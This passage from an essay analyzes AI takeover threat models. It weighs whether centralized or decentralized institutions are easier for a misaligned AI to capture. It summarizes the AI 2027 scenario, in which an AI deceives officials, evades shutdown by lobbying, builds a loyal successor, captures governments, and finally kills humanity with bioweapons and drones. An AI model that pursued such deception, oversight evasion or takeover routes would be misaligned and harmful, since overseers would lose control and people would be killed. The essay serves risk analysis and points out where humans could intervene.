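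If this is right, decentralized human institutions could all rely on the same decision-maker. Fifty governments advised by copies of one model would look independent, but a flaw in the model would affect all fifty. The economists' claim that one AI would eventually dominate is less certain, because it assumes that leaders gain ground faster than followers can copy them, which may not hold outside a period of rapid self-improvement.

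### Taking one country first

Some takeover scenarios combine capturing institutions with bypassing them. In the plan discussed earlier, an AI secretly captures one country, builds its robots there, and then kills everyone else with diseases, drones and nuclear weapons. If the country is a nuclear power, capturing it also gives the AI nuclear weapons.

The AI takes over only one country because governments differ. It might rule a dictatorship by advising the dictator, but in a democracy it would need a candidate who could win elections, and elsewhere it might have to stage a coup. Doing all of this at once would be very difficult, so these differences protect most countries for a while, during which other AIs might take over other countries.

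A divided world is vulnerable because the AI can choose its target. It needs only one country whose government is easy to control from the top, even one with few people. Binder points out that a state with a small population and automated industry could have far more firepower than a much larger state without such industry. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

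### Special economic zones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is the most detailed story of a mixed route. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI, Agent-4, that is secretly working against it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

| Date in the story | What the AI gains | Who has to agree |
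|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 stays in use despite evidence that it is misaligned | A committee of company and government representatives, by 6 votes to 4 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 gets more autonomy and becomes an adviser to senior officials | OpenBrain and the US administration |
| 2028 | AI runs special economic zones that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | The American and Chinese governments, investors and workers |
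| 2029 | A shared successor replaces the American and Chinese AIs, and zones open around the world | Both governments and the new host countries |
| Early 2030 | Factories expand onto land that people were using | Governments that the AI already controls |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Nobody |

Only the last step bypasses human institutions. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but people might still "pull the plug", so it lobbies and gives excellent advice instead. The special economic zones depend on governments waiving their usual rules and on investors putting in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere build the factories, following the AI's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. The robot economy also grows faster because it can trade with the human one.

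At first, the AI gets officials' consent by deceiving them. They could refuse, but they agree because they think the AI is on their side and they fear losing to China. By 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media, and it has little trouble getting permission for anything. Cotra cites the scenario as an example of how AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what they need.

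The story lends some support to both sides of the argument about centralization, because power is too concentrated inside one project while countries coordinate too little. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Many members of Congress want to stop AI, and foreign governments demand a pause, but the decision belongs to ten people, who vote six to four to continue. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and distributing power more widely might have stopped Agent-4 there. Later, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his country is winning. An authority over both countries could have imposed that pause.

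A story can't prove how a real AI would behave, and its authors say they explored many other versions and are not particularly attached to this one. But it is still informative that forecasters willing to imagine an extraordinarily capable AI had it spend more than two years asking for permission.

### How the answer changes as AI becomes more capable

An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has the most to gain from capturing governments and firms, because they already organize those workers. At this stage, it matters a great deal how centralized the government is, because that largely determines how many people the AI must deceive or control before the rest obey.

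As robots replace human workers, an AI has less reason to capture existing institutions for their labour, but it still needs protection, because even a fully self-sufficient AI could lose a war. If it controlled a nuclear-armed state, other countries would hesitate to bomb its factories, and if it controlled the states most likely to attack it, they would not attack at all. Capture therefore remains useful until the AI is both self-sufficient and strong enough to defeat any government that opposes it.

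Centralization would matter much less then. A capable central government might resist more effectively, and scattered communities might survive longer, but an AI that was certain to win would not need the institutions of either kind of society. People in a decentralized world would be in the position of the Comanches and Mapuche once a much larger society had the means and motive to occupy their land.

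The argument that centralization is irrelevant is therefore most convincing for an AI that no longer needs people and can already beat them, but it leaves out how the AI reached that point. Unless the AI invented something like microscopic self-copying machines very early, it would probably have spent years depending on people for chips, electricity and legal protection, and a society that was easy to capture could have shortened those years considerably. Cotra suggests that a present-day model trying to take over would have to take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for these steps. Many of them need somebody's approval. In *AI 2027*, people probably last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the first special economic zone opens and about two and a half years before the attack.
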